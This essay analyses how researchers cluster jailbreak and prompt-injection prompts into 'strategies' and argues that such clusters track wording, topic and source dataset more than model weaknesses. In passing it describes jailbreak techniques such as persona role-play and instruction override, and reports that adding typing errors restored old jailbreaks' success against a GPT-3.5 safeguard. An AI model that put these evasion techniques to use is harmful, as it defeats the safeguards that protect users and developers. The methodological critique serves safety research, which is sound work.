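# Can clustered jailbreak strategies be trusted as a map of a model's weaknesses?

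## How jailbreak prompts are grouped into strategies

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, like those for help with fraud or a recipe for poison. The training leaves gaps, and users have looked for them since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. People post jailbreaks on forums, copy them and alter them, so a collection soon grows to hundreds or thousands of texts, many of them near-duplicates.

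To find out what a collection of jailbreak prompts contains, researchers often link similar prompts in a network and use an algorithm to split the network into groups. They read the groups as the strategies that attackers use. Some readers go further and treat each group as a class of weakness in the model. On that reading, the list of groups is a map of what the developer has to repair, and a test that includes a few prompts from every group seems to cover all of it.

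That last step rests on several assumptions, and the computation checks almost none of them. Following the procedure from the raw prompts onward shows where they come in.

### The strategy and the request

A jailbreak prompt combines a harmful request with a strategy for getting the model to comply, such as giving it a character to play, using an unusual encoding, or claiming special authority. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) treats the request and the strategy as independent dimensions, since a harm can result from several techniques, each of which can serve many harms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) bases its test on this separation. The evaluator gives the model the bare request (the "seed prompt"), then the same request after an adversarial transformation (the "attack prompt"), and measures how much the model's safety behaviour worsens between the two.

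A clustering algorithm does not separate the strategy from the request. It groups prompts by their text, which may contain both, so the groups can turn out to be topics. Sometimes that is the intention. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) sorts plain harmful requests about cyberattacks, with no strategy attached, into 14 clusters, the same number as its predefined attack categories. Some broad categories, including malware and social engineering, were scattered over several clusters. The paper attributes this to the diversity of those categories and concludes that the clustering validates the taxonomy. That conclusion seems generous, because the researchers chose the number of clusters to match the taxonomy, and if scattering counts as diversity, it is hard to say what result would have counted against it. In any case, the clusters show what people ask for, not how a jailbreak works.

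### From a collection of prompts to a graph

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest early example of sorting jailbreaks by strategy. Shen and colleagues gathered jailbreaks that ordinary users had shared, using 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. The first version, posted in August 2023, covered 666 jailbreaks, and the May 2024 revision covered 1,405, dating from December 2022 to December 2023. The chatbots these prompts targeted, mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old, but the procedure is easy to follow and later researchers still use variants of it.

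The researchers relied mostly on the people who shared prompts to identify jailbreaks, picking out posts that carried tags such as "jailbreak" or "bypass", or that came from a forum devoted to the subject. As a check, three people independently labelled 200 prompts drawn at random from the jailbreaks and 200 from the ordinary prompts. Their agreement was almost perfect (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement), so people can recognise jailbreaks consistently. The sorting doesn't take into account whether a prompt works, so the same group can contain a prompt that never worked on any model and one that nearly always does.

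Most of these texts were reusable wrappers to which a user could attach any question. When Shen and colleagues tested them on models, they supplied the questions themselves, 30 for each of 13 forbidden scenarios. An advantage of this dataset is that the prompts contain little of the request itself, so the groups have a fair chance of reflecting how people built the prompts.

The next step is to measure how similar the prompts are. Shen and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. This distance is usually converted to a similarity by dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. Changing "cluster" to "clutter" takes one substitution in seven letters, so their similarity is 0.86. Changing "cluster" to "group" takes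 seven edits, so their similarity is 0, even though the two words mean nearly the same thing.

The main alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model called an encoder assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Embeddings can capture the relation between words like "cluster" and "group". Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by counting characters. They also computed a 384-number embedding for each prompt, but only to plot the collection.

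To turn the pairwise similarities into a graph, the researcher chooses a threshold and joins two prompts with an edge when their similarity exceeds it. Shen and colleagues chose 0.5 after looking at the distribution of similarities across all pairs. In the first version, this kept 0.457 percent of the possible edges, about one pair in 219. Jailbreaks are long (those from Reddit averaged some 500 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads), and two texts of that length seldom share half their characters in order unless somebody copied one and edited it. An edge in this graph therefore, more often than not, joins two prompts that derive from the same text.

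No rule requires the threshold to be 0.5. Raising it deletes edges, so groups split or lose members, and lowering it adds edges, so groups merge. Because the threshold applies to pairs of prompts rather than whole groups, two prompts that don't resemble each other can end up in the same group if a chain of intermediate versions connects them. Shen and colleagues report an average closeness score for each large group, which gives a rough idea of how common this was. The score is 1 when every prompt in the group has a direct edge to every other, and it falls as the chains get longer. In the first version, the eight largest groups scored between 0.590 and 0.975. The groups at the high end consist of near-copies of a single text, while those at the low end are looser and partly connected through intermediate prompts.

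### How an algorithm splits the graph

The next step is to divide the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with more edges among themselves than expected by chance. The nodes here are prompts, not the people who wrote them. A division that puts every node into exactly one community is called a partition.

In *Community detection in networks*, a guide for people who use these methods, Fortunato and Hric (2016) call the problem ill-defined because researchers have not agreed on what a community is, and so have no agreed way to compare detection algorithms. Under one well-known definition, a group is a strong community if each node has more edges inside the group than outside it. Under another, each node needs only more edges to its own group than to any other single group. A node with four edges inside its group and two to each of three other groups fails the first test, because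 it has six edges outside the group, but passes the second, because no other group receives more than two. Whether the graph contains a strong community there therefore depends on the definition used.

Shen and colleagues settled on the Louvain algorithm, one of the most widely used for dividing a graph into groups. It searches for a division with high modularity, a score that compares the share of edges inside groups with the share expected if the edges were placed at random and each node kept the same number of edges.

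1. Every prompt starts in a group of its own.
2. The algorithm takes the prompts one at a time. For each, it works out how the modularity would change if the prompt moved into the group of one of its neighbours, and makes the move that raises the score most. If no move raises it, the prompt stays put. The algorithm goes round the whole graph in this way until a full round brings no more moves.
3. Each group then shrinks to a single node. The edges between two groups merge into one edge with a weight equal to their sum, and the edges inside a group become a loop from the new node to itself.
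4. The algorithm runs the same procedure on the smaller graph, so that whole groups now merge. It stops when no merger raises the score.

Louvain computes the number of groups itself. This makes it more objective in one respect than k-means, another common method, in which the researcher chooses the number beforehand and gets that many groups whatever the data are like. But Louvain only takes the best step available at the moment, so it cannot go through a worse partition to reach a better one, and its result can depend on the order in which it visits the prompts. Most implementations shuffle that order at random, so two runs on the same graph may give different partitions.

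Louvain found 131 communities among the 1,405 jailbreaks, but 119 of them (90.84 percent) held fewer than nine prompts. Shen and colleagues concentrated on 11 large communities, although 12 had nine or more prompts by these figures. The first version of the paper justified this focus by hypothesizing that larger communities are more prevalent and so more likely to contain effective attacks.

Finally, the researchers named the large communities by hand. For each one, they listed the words that were common inside it and rare elsewhere, picked out the most central prompt, marked the phrases it shared with other members, and then read the prompts and chose a label. The labels are useful, but they describe different kinds of things. "Virtualization" describes how a prompt is built, with an invented world framing the rest of the text. "Start Prompt" describes how the text begins. "Basic" and "Advanced"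 are grades of sophistication. "Toxic" refers to the output, since its prompts demand profanity in every sentence, which is closer to a request than to a strategy. The 11 names identify groups of similar text, though a reader who sees them in a table will probably take them for 11 ways of attacking a model.

### Why Louvain, and what the choice leaves open

Before choosing an algorithm, Shen and colleagues ran four on their graph. Greedy modularity starts from single nodes, as Louvain does, and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises modularity most. Label propagation (LPC in the paper) gives each node a label, then has it adopt the most common label among its neighbours. Girvan–Newman starts from the whole graph and removes, one by one, the edges that lie on the most shortest paths, until the graph splits into separate groups. The researchers repeated the comparison when the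 dataset grew.

| Algorithm | Modularity, 666 prompts | Communities, 666 prompts | Modularity, 1,405 prompts | Communities, 1,405 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louvain | 0.816 | 74 | 0.851 | 131 |
| Greedy modularity | 0.812 | 74 | 0.843 | 130 |
| Label propagation | 0.813 | 77 | 0.845 | 140 |
| Girvan–Newman | 0.717 | 73 | 0.803 | 127 |

Louvain was chosen because it had the highest modularity on both datasets. This is a little circular, since Louvain is designed to raise modularity and would be expected to score highest on it. But its lead was narrow. On the larger dataset, label propagation, which doesn't use modularity at all, came within 0.006 of Louvain's score while producing nine more communities.

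We can't tell from the number of communities whether the four algorithms produced similar partitions. In the first version, Louvain and greedy modularity both found 74 communities, but these might have been the same 74 or have had little in common. The paper compares the algorithms by score and number of communities but reports no measure of how far their partitions agree, so readers can't tell whether a different algorithm would have produced the same named strategies.

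Shen and colleagues also don't say what happened to isolated prompts, those too unlike any other to have an edge. Figures from the paper's first version suggest that these prompts were dropped before the communities were counted. In that version, the eight largest of the 74 communities held 196 of the 666 prompts, and the smallest of the eight had nine members. If the other 66 communities held all the remaining 470 prompts, they averaged just over seven members each, and none had more than nine. Such even sizes are possible but would be odd in a graph whose large communities range from nine to 43 members. Louvain also leaves each prompt without edges in a group of its own, so a few hundred isolated prompts would have produced a few hundred communities, not 74. If they were dropped, the "131 communities" cover only prompts that somebody had copied and leave out a sizeable part of the collection,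 including its most unusual prompts.

### Measuring whether two partitions agree

Two scores are commonly used to compare different groupings of the same prompts, which the paper does not do. Suppose one algorithm divides six prompts into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, while another divides them into {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. The two algorithms disagree only about where C belongs.

The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, works with pairs. Six prompts make 15 pairs. The first partition puts six of these pairs together in a group, and the second puts seven together. Four pairs are together in both: A with B, and the three pairs among D, E and F. Six more pairs are apart in both. The partitions thus agree on ten pairs out of 15, or 67 percent, which sounds respectable until one asks how well chance would have done. Keep the sizes of the groups and deal the prompts into them at random, and on average 6 × 7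 / 15 = 2.8 pairs will be together in both partitions. The ARI corrects for this:

ARI = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The maximum is the average of six and seven, 6.5, so the score is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. An ARI of 1 means that the partitions are identical, and random dealing gives 0 on average. The score can also be negative. If the second partition had been {A, D} and {B, C, E, F}, only two pairs would be together in both partitions, and the ARI would be −0.22.

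Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies the same kind of correction to mutual information, which measures how much one learns about a prompt's group in one partition from knowing its group in the other. In the example, a prompt in {A, B} must also be in {A, B, C}, and a prompt in {C, D, E, F} is probably in {D, E, F}. Averaged over the six prompts, the mutual information is 0.46 bits. The amount expected by chance is 0.18 bits, and the maximum is usually taken to be the average uncertainty of the two partitions, 0.96 bits. The AMI is therefore (0.46 − 0.18) / (0.96 − 0.18), or about 0.36.

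Misplacing one of six prompts lowered both scores to about a third. A single prompt hardly matters in a large graph, but the two scores can differ there. The ARI counts pairs of prompts, and a community of 43 contains 903 pairs while a community of eight contains 28. It therefore depends mainly on the large communities and can stay high even when an algorithm thoroughly reshuffles the small ones. The AMI is more sensitive to changes in small communities. It would be sensible to report both scores for a graph like that of Shen and colleagues, where nine communities in ten have fewer than nine members.

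### From a group of prompts to a weakness in the model

Even if the groups are sound, a developer may learn very little from them about the model's weaknesses, because they are groups of similar texts. Prompts in different groups may exploit the same weakness, and a single group may contain prompts that exploit several.

A vulnerability class is a set of attacks that succeed through the same failure in the model, so that repairing the failure stops them all, whether or not the prompts resemble each other. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to identifying such classes than clustering does, because it sorts attacks by the shortcoming in training that they exploit. The first shortcoming is mismatched generalisation, where safety training did not cover some kinds of input that the model can handle. The second is competing objectives,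 where the training to follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse. The third is a lack of robustness to small changes in the input. A fourth category covers attacks that exploit two or more of these shortcomings. The taxonomy relies on expert judgement about why an attack succeeds. To show that its categories are vulnerability classes, someone would have to repair one of the failures and see which attacks stopped working.

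Attacks that stop working at the same time do not necessarily exploit the same weakness. When Shen and colleagues tried their prompts on successive releases of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of the large communities of prompts fell from 0.671 on the June 2023 release to 0.103 on the November release, and the rate for small communities fell too. But the November release also refused to add 1 and 1 when the question was placed inside one of the old jailbreak prompts, and the researchers supposed that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak attempts. Introducing typing errors into a few words restored much of the prompts' success. This suggests that the safeguard blocked familiar texts without fixing the underlying failure or failures.

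The inference from a grouping to a map of weaknesses can now be set out as an argument with six premises.

1. Similar text means a similar attack.
2. The groups are in the data, and the score did not produce them.
3. Another run, another sample or another method would find the same groups again.
4. Each attack belongs to one group.
5. Each group exploits its own failure in the model.
6. The groups cover the failures that matter.

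If all six conditions hold, the list of groups is a list of the model's important weaknesses. The conditions are largely independent, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the next. For example, a grouping that comes out the same on every run may sort prompts by author, length or source website rather than by strategy.

Evidence from prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will process, supports this worry. *SoK* (2026), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of computer security survey, uses embeddings and k-means to group 4,663 prompt injection templates into ten clusters. In six of the ten, only one source dataset supplies 15 percent or more of the templates. In three of those six, that dataset is the ASB benchmark, and those three clusters hold 2,000 templates in total. *SoK* notes that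 the clusters follow the way the templates were built. The groups do exist in the data. But they exist at least partly because a few teams each wrote many templates in their own style, and a different choice of datasets would have given a different map.

The usual methods assume that each attack belongs to one group. Louvain and k-means both return partitions, so they assign every prompt to a single group even when it fits three equally well. Fortunato and Hric describe the alternative, a "cover", in which groups may overlap. Jailbreaks seem to need a cover because, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker usually assembles one from several distinct techniques, some of which carry the request while others only support it. For example, the prompts in Shen and colleagues' "Advanced" community override earlier instructions, claim special privileges, mislead the model about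 the facts and insist on an answer, all in one text.

Shen and colleagues found 131 communities of jailbreak prompts, but the domain-based taxonomy lists only three basic shortcomings of training, so the groups and the failures cannot match one to one. If both numbers are right, many communities must share a failure, and the groups do not mark separate weaknesses. Alternatively, the three shortcomings may be too coarse, each containing many failures that a developer would have to repair one at a time. Deciding between these explanations takes experiments on the model, because a more careful count of the groups would fit either one.

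Clustering can only cover the prompts that were collected. Shen and colleagues studied jailbreaks that people share, which leaves out those that an optimisation program generates automatically. They found one community, "Anarchy", only on Discord, where the posters asked one another not to spread the prompts to public platforms for fear of detection. Other groups presumably kept researchers out, so their prompts are missing from the graph. The graph also includes small communities that the study neither named nor analysed individually. A random sample of 129 prompts from these communities had an average success rate of 0.644 on GPT-3.5, against 0.685 for the large, named communities.

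## Whether similar text means a similar attack

A similarity score combines everything two prompts have in common into one number. Two prompts may score as similar because somebody copied wording from one to the other, because they share a topic such as malware or an author, or because they come from a dataset whose makers wrote every entry to one pattern. They may also use the same strategy, which is the only similarity useful to a reader who treats the clusters as ways of attacking a model. The first premise, that similar text means a similar attack, therefore holds only when strategy affects the score more than the other similarities do, which depends on the measure.

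### Families of edited text

Edit distance measures differences in wording and almost nothing else. Most edges in Shen and colleagues' graph probably join edited versions of one text, so its communities should behave like groups of prompts copied and edited from earlier ones, and they do. The earliest prompt in the "Basic" community appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and about a month later edited versions turned up on other Reddit forums and on Discord. Prompts reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. The large communities circulated for 208 days on average and spread over seven sources, while the small ones lasted 42 days and reached two. Shen and colleagues suppose that people pass on the prompts that work and drop the rest.

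These families are real, and a moderator can use them to trace where a text came from. But where a text came from doesn't show how the attack works, and texts from different families can work the same way. This seems to have happened in the jailbreak graph, where the name of one invented persona is the top keyword in four of the 11 large communities. The texts around the name differ enough for edit distance to separate them, and they may differ in strategy too. Still, four groups built around the same character are hardly four independent discoveries about the model.

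Near-identical texts can also have very different results. Against the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5, the most effective old prompts succeeded at a rate of 0.477 unaltered and 0.857 with typing errors in 10 percent of their words. An altered prompt is still far more than half identical to the original, so the two versions would be placed in one group. They are the same attack if attacks are defined by the idea they put to the model, but not if they are defined by how often they get past the safeguard.

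### Moving the threshold

The number of groups also depends on where the researcher sets the similarity threshold. For example, six invented prompts, A to F, might have these similarities: A–B 0.85, D–E 0.72, B–C 0.62, C–D 0.48, A–C 0.44 and E–F 0.35. Every other pair is below 0.30.

| Threshold | Edges | Connected pieces | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | six single prompts | 6 |
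| 0.7 | A–B, D–E | {A, B}, {D, E}, {C}, {F} | 4 |
| 0.5 | also B–C | {A, B, C}, {D, E}, {F} | 3 |
| 0.4 | also C–D and A–C | {A, B, C, D, E}, {F} | 2 |
| 0.3 | also E–F | all six together | 1 |

The prompts are the same in every row. Louvain, a community detection algorithm, then runs on the pieces. It can split a piece into smaller groups, and at 0.4 it would separate {A, B, C} from {D, E} again, but it never joins two pieces that have no edge between them. The threshold therefore sets the minimum number of groups Louvain can return.

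Suppose that A, B and C are versions of one text, that D and E are versions of another, and that both texts use the same strategy while F uses a different one. The correct grouping then puts A to E together and leaves F alone. Only the threshold of 0.4 produces those two pieces, and Louvain would then split the larger one. A researcher would have to know the strategies already to see that 0.4 is the right threshold, because the six similarities don't show it. The distribution of similarities, which Shen and colleagues used to choose their threshold, contains no information about strategy.

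### What embeddings respond to

Embeddings can place prompts close together even when they share no wording, so they should recognize reworded versions of a strategy better than edit distance does. Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. However, developers train encoders to capture meaning, and much of the meaning of a complete jailbreak is in its request.

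*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated attacks, measured how much the similarity between jailbreak prompts depends on the request and how much on the strategy. The test used 50 harmful requests, two published lists of strategies and two encoders. Pairs of prompts with the same request and the same strategy had an average similarity of about 0.7. Pairs with only the request in common averaged between 0.55 and 0.65, and pairs with only the strategy in common averaged between 0.35 and 0.40. Changing the request lowered the similarity two to five times as much as changing the strategy did.

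With averages like these, no threshold picks out strategy. A threshold of 0.5 joins the typical pair that shares a request but not the typical pair that shares only a strategy, so the groups will be topics. Lowering it to 0.3 also joins the pairs that share only a strategy, and the groups merge. The effect of a threshold also depends on the encoder. On one of the two lists, pairs with only a strategy in common averaged 0.35 under one encoder and 0.40 under the other, so at a threshold of 0.38 the choice of encoder would decide whether the typical pair is joined. Individual pairs scatter around these averages, so a real graph would be less clear-cut. The reusable wrappers that Shen and colleagues collected should also be less affected, because they contain little of the request.

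A map of attacks on AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as browsers, has the same layout. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition to make agents misbehave. The researchers embedded the successful attacks and plotted them in two dimensions. The larger clusters corresponded to the behaviour the attacker wanted, and the smaller clusters inside them corresponded to strategies. If that layout is usual, one strategy can appear in many of the larger clusters, and a researcher who counts only those will be counting target behaviours rather than strategies. However, this evidence comes from reading a plot, and plots of this kind distort distances.

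A prompt can resemble a jailbreak without being an attack. When Shen and colleagues plotted embeddings of all the prompts they had collected, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts about games and stories, in which a user asks the chatbot to play a character. Many jailbreaks do work through role-play, so grouping prompts by genre did in a sense capture their strategy, but it could not separate users who wanted a story from those trying to get around the rules.

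### The mark of the source

The dataset a text comes from can dominate its embedding in much the same way as its topic does. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, studied political texts, with no attacks among them, and their account of the problem is general. They treat an embedding as a sum:

embedding = topic part + source part + everything else

Researchers compare two texts by taking the dot product of their embeddings. Because each embedding is a sum of parts such as topic and source, the dot product contains the term researchers want, which compares topic with topic, but also one that compares source with source and several mixed terms. The source term makes two texts from the same source more similar, whatever they are about. Fan and colleagues attribute this effect partly to training. Developers often train an encoder on batches that each come from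 a single source, so the encoder is rarely trained to compare texts across sources, and texts from different sources can drift into separate regions.

To see how much damage this does, Fan and colleagues pooled newspaper articles, summaries of bills in the US Congress and executive orders, all of which experts had already sorted into the same 21 topics. They clustered the pool with k-means and compared the clusters with the topics. Then they erased the source from the embeddings and clustered again. The erasure uses a projection P that leaves no covariance between the embeddings and the source,

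Cov(PX, C) = 0,

where X is the embedding and C the source, and among such projections they take the one that changes the embeddings least. Afterwards no linear classifier can identify the source better than by always guessing the commonest one. Agreement with the topics improved for all ten encoders that they tried. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small encoder that *The Art of the Jailbreak* used on its harmful requests, the ARI rose from 0.096 to 0.205. That doubles the score and still leaves it low, so the source was only part of the trouble.

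Erasure has two drawbacks when applied to collections of jailbreaks. The first is that it requires knowing the source of each text, and people copy jailbreaks without saying where they found them. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) tries to infer the source in such cases from the geometry of the embeddings alone. The second drawback is harder to overcome. If one dataset supplies nearly all the examples of a strategy, a projection that removes information about the source will also remove most of the information about the strategy.

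### The PIAtlas experiment

The fullest test of the premise uses prompt injections. In *SoK* (October 2026), Damianakis and Psounis introduced PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how their text is built, regardless of what they ask for or how they reach the model. It has six classes, divided into 34 techniques. They asked whether injections built the same way also lie close together in embedding space.

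Prompt injection and jailbreaking can both use invented personas and instructions not to refuse, but they are not the same. An injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user, and its aim can be innocent in itself. For example, text that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor breaks only the shop's rules. The survey leaves out dedicated jailbreak benchmarks, so its results apply to jailbreaks only by analogy.

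Damianakis and Psounis first replaced the request in each of the 4,663 templates with a placeholder, which should remove much of the topic effect that Song and colleagues measured. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then labelled each template with every technique it could find and quoted the words that showed it. Because attacks usually combine techniques, this produced 631 different sets of labels, with an average of about seven templates per set. The researchers also embedded the same texts in three ways: using the encoder F2LLM without an instruction, using F2LLM with an instruction to represent the text's rhetorical strategy and not its topic or task, and using another encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, without an instruction.

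They clustered each set of embeddings with four algorithms. They set k-means, a Gaussian mixture and Ward's method to produce 33 clusters, matching the number of techniques in the labels. The Gaussian mixture fits bell-shaped clouds to the points, and Ward's method repeatedly merges the two groups whose union increases the spread least. HDBSCAN finds dense regions, determines the number of clusters itself and discards points in sparse regions as noise. The table gives the AMI between the clusters and the sets of labels.

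| | F2LLM, no instruction | F2LLM, instructed | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.363 | 0.514 | 0.261 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.355 | 0.508 | 0.261 |
| Ward | 0.286 | 0.388 | 0.268 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.135 | 0.093 | 0.014 |
| Clusters found by HDBSCAN | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Templates HDBSCAN discarded | 70% | 7% | 81% |

Damianakis and Psounis infer that much of the construction can be recovered from the text alone, because the instructed encoder reached an AMI about halfway between chance and a perfect match with no training on the labels. The score is better than it looks, since 33 clusters cannot match 631 categories exactly and an AMI of 1 was therefore impossible. Adding one sentence of instruction raised the k-means score from 0.36 to 0.51, so an encoder's usual tendency to group text by topic can be at least partly corrected.

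The same figures show how much a map of attacks depends on its maker's choices. The templates are identical in every column, yet the AMI under k-means ranges from 0.26 to 0.51. The number of clusters also depends on the algorithm. With the instructed encoder, k-means returned 33 clusters because Damianakis and Psounis had fixed the number at 33, while HDBSCAN found two. They set the HDBSCAN results aside as not comparable, which is fair for the scores. But they also conjecture that attacks lie in dense regions separated by sparse gaps, with one region for each way of building an attack, and HDBSCAN is the algorithm in the table that looks for such regions. Either it works badly in a space of 5,120 dimensions, or the regions do not exist, at least for these encoders.

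To make the published map, Damianakis and Psounis reduced the instructed embeddings to two dimensions and ran k-means on the resulting points for every number of clusters from 8 to 40. They kept ten clusters because that number gave the highest silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next closest one. They had compared several ways of reducing the embeddings and chosen the one that agreed best with the taxonomy. The labels therefore influenced the map through this choice, even though the clustering itself didn't use them.

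As a baseline, Damianakis and Psounis grouped the templates by source dataset, with no encoder or clustering, and this grouping had an AMI of 0.40 with the labels. Only two of the twelve combinations in the table score higher, the instructed encoder with k-means and with the Gaussian mixture. Part of their lead comes from the ASB benchmark, whose 2,000 templates consist of five wrappers, each combined with the same 400 tool names. Without ASB, the instructed encoder scores 0.37, averaged over five runs of k-means, and the grouping by dataset scores 0.32. The encoder therefore captures a little information about the labels beyond what the source dataset provides.

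If similar text means a similar attack, two templates with identical technique labels should tend to share a cluster, whoever wrote them. On the published map, 0.3 percent of pairs with identical labels but from different datasets shared a cluster, compared with 15 percent of pairs drawn at random from the whole collection.

That comparison is slightly unfair because both members of many random pairs come from the same dataset. The full breakdown, which gives the percentage of pairs that share a cluster, allows a fairer comparison. "Same labels" means that both members of a pair have an identical set of techniques.

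| Clustering | Same labels, same dataset | Different labels, same dataset | Same labels, different datasets | Different labels, different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published map, 10 clusters | 97.8 | 39.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Instructed F2LLM, k-means | 47.8 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| F2LLM, no instruction, k-means | 19.5 | 11.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3, k-means | 11.0 | 13.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The right-hand columns are evidence against the premise. When two templates come from different datasets, sharing a strategy never makes them more likely to share a cluster, and in three of the four rows it makes them less likely. A developer who treated one cluster as a whole strategy, and repaired the model against it, could miss the same strategy when another research team worded it differently.

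The left-hand columns are the best evidence that similar text does mean a similar attack. Within a dataset, the instructed encoder put templates with the same labels together five times as often as templates with different labels. On the map, the rates were 98 percent for the same labels and 39 percent for different labels. The three ASB clusters on the map all contain the same 400 tool names and differ only in the techniques of their wrappers, so the encoder did not separate them by subject matter. But each ASB wrapper occurs 400 times with little changed except the tool name, which makes nearly 80,000 pairs of near-copies per wrapper. Much of the success within datasets may therefore come from grouping near-copies of the same text, as in the edit-distance result.

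The 0.3 percent figure also needs some caution. Two of the largest clusters on the map, one with 800 templates from ASB and one with 738 mainly from two other datasets, have the same dominant techniques, a plain command with some emphasis. Pairs between these two clusters probably make up a large part of the count, so the figure may reflect the plainest attacks more than elaborate ones. A breakdown by technique would show whether it does.

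### Whether the labels are right

All these comparisons take the labels as the standard, but the labels have faults. As a check, one of the researchers labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels overlapped heavily but were identical for only 56 percent of the templates. That share may be higher in the clustered collection, because the sample included extra examples of the rarer classes and many templates from outside the collection. Labelling errors make a score less reliable if it counts two templates as the same only when every technique matches. Damianakis and Psounis argue that the encoder must be the limiting factor because two runs of the labelling model agreed almost perfectly, but a model can repeat its own mistakes. Labelling errors cannot explain why the map separates templates by dataset. Whatever their labels, at most 1.3 percent of pairs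 of templates from different datasets share a cluster.

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, raise a more general objection to marking clusters against labels. They criticise treating a known attribute of the nodes as the true grouping and faulting an algorithm that fails to find it. The ground truth would be the process that produced the network's edges, which nobody knows for real networks. A poor match with the labels may mean that the algorithm did badly, but it may also mean that the labels are unrelated to the network, that the network has no groups, or that the labels and the groups describe different aspects of it.

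Peel and colleagues give the example of a karate club whose 34 members split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers have long tested algorithms on the club's friendship network by checking whether they recover the factions. Peel and colleagues scored many two-way divisions of the network under a standard statistical model and found two separate peaks in the scores. The lower peak corresponds to the factions, and the higher one to a division between leaders and followers. An algorithm that returns the second division fails the test, even though it has found a real pattern in the network.

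Something like this probably happened with PIAtlas. Within datasets, the strategy labels do predict which templates share a cluster, but the clusters mainly follow the habits of the teams that wrote the templates. The mismatch between clusters and labels does not prove that k-means failed or that the taxonomy is wrong. It does weaken the case for calling the clusters strategies, because agreement with the labels was supposed to be the evidence for doing so.

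The communities that algorithms find in a network often don't match the known attributes of its nodes. In 2014, Fortunato, Hric and Richard Darst ran about ten algorithms, including Louvain, on networks whose nodes had known attributes, such as an internet provider's country or a student's graduation year. On the small networks commonly used for testing, the communities matched the attributes fairly well. On all but one of the large networks, normalised mutual information (which runs from 0 to 1 and isn't corrected for chance) rarely rose above 0.3 and sometimes fell below 0.1, even though the researchers kept each algorithm's best score on each network. The jailbreak graph could also be an exception, but whoever names its groups needs to show that it is.

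Peel and colleagues also prove that this problem has no general solution. Any given network could have come from several different processes, each with its own true groups, so the network alone cannot determine which groups are the true ones. In a graph of jailbreaks, a dense group might exist because one person's text spread through the forums or because many people independently followed the same recipe, and the edges could be the same in both cases. A second theorem states that every method has the same accuracy, measured by AMI, when averaged over all possible problems. However, Peel and colleagues conclude that a method can do well on a restricted class of networks if its assumptions suit the way those networks arise. For jailbreaks, that means first deciding whether the edges come from copying or from shared ideas.

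Labels can still be useful if we only want to know whether they are related to a network. Peel and colleagues propose a test for this. It divides the nodes by their labels and calculates how many bits are needed to describe the edges, given that division. It then shuffles the labels among the nodes many times and counts how often a shuffled set needs as few bits as the real one. If that almost never happens, the labels are related to the edges. In nine networks of malaria parasite genes, the label was the genome each gene came from, a seemingly natural choice. Only one of the nine tests gave a probability below 0.05, about what one might expect by chance. In a law firm's networks of friendship, advice and joint work, several attributes of the lawyers passed the test, and Peel and colleagues conclude that none of them should be treated as the ground truth.

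A researcher could run the same test on a graph of jailbreaks, first with strategy labels, then with the source website, then with the author's account. All three might well pass, because the test detects weak relations as readily as strong ones, but a failure on the strategy labels would be hard to dismiss.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections hidden in web pages, uses a separate method for each kind of similarity. It groups prompts by wording to find templates. To find the attackers' objectives, it clusters embeddings, which makes sense if embeddings mostly reflect the request, and people then label the clusters by hand. To identify techniques, it uses a language model instead of clustering. The model compares each prompt with a written description of each technique and estimates whether the description applies, and the researchers review every label. This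 method can assign several techniques to one prompt, and rewording matters less. But somebody has to write the list of techniques beforehand, and people use clustering largely because they hope to find strategies that nobody has listed yet.

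## What a high modularity score shows

Researchers usually cite high modularity as evidence that the groups are in the data and are not artifacts of the score. Louvain reached 0.851 on Shen and colleagues' graph, out of a maximum of 1. Newman and Girvan (2004), who introduced modularity in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, wrote that networks with strong communities typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7 and that higher values are rare. By that standard, the jailbreak graph has unusually clear groups. But Newman and Girvan also pointed out that the algorithms always produce some division, even of a random network. So 0.851 means little until we know what a graph without separate classes of nodes would score.

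### Calculating the score

Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, write the modularity of a partition as

Q = sum over groups of [ e_i/m − (d_i/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, e_i is the number of edges with both ends in group i, and d_i is the total degree of group i, which is the number of edge ends attached to its nodes. Every edge has two ends, so the degrees of all the nodes add up to 2m.

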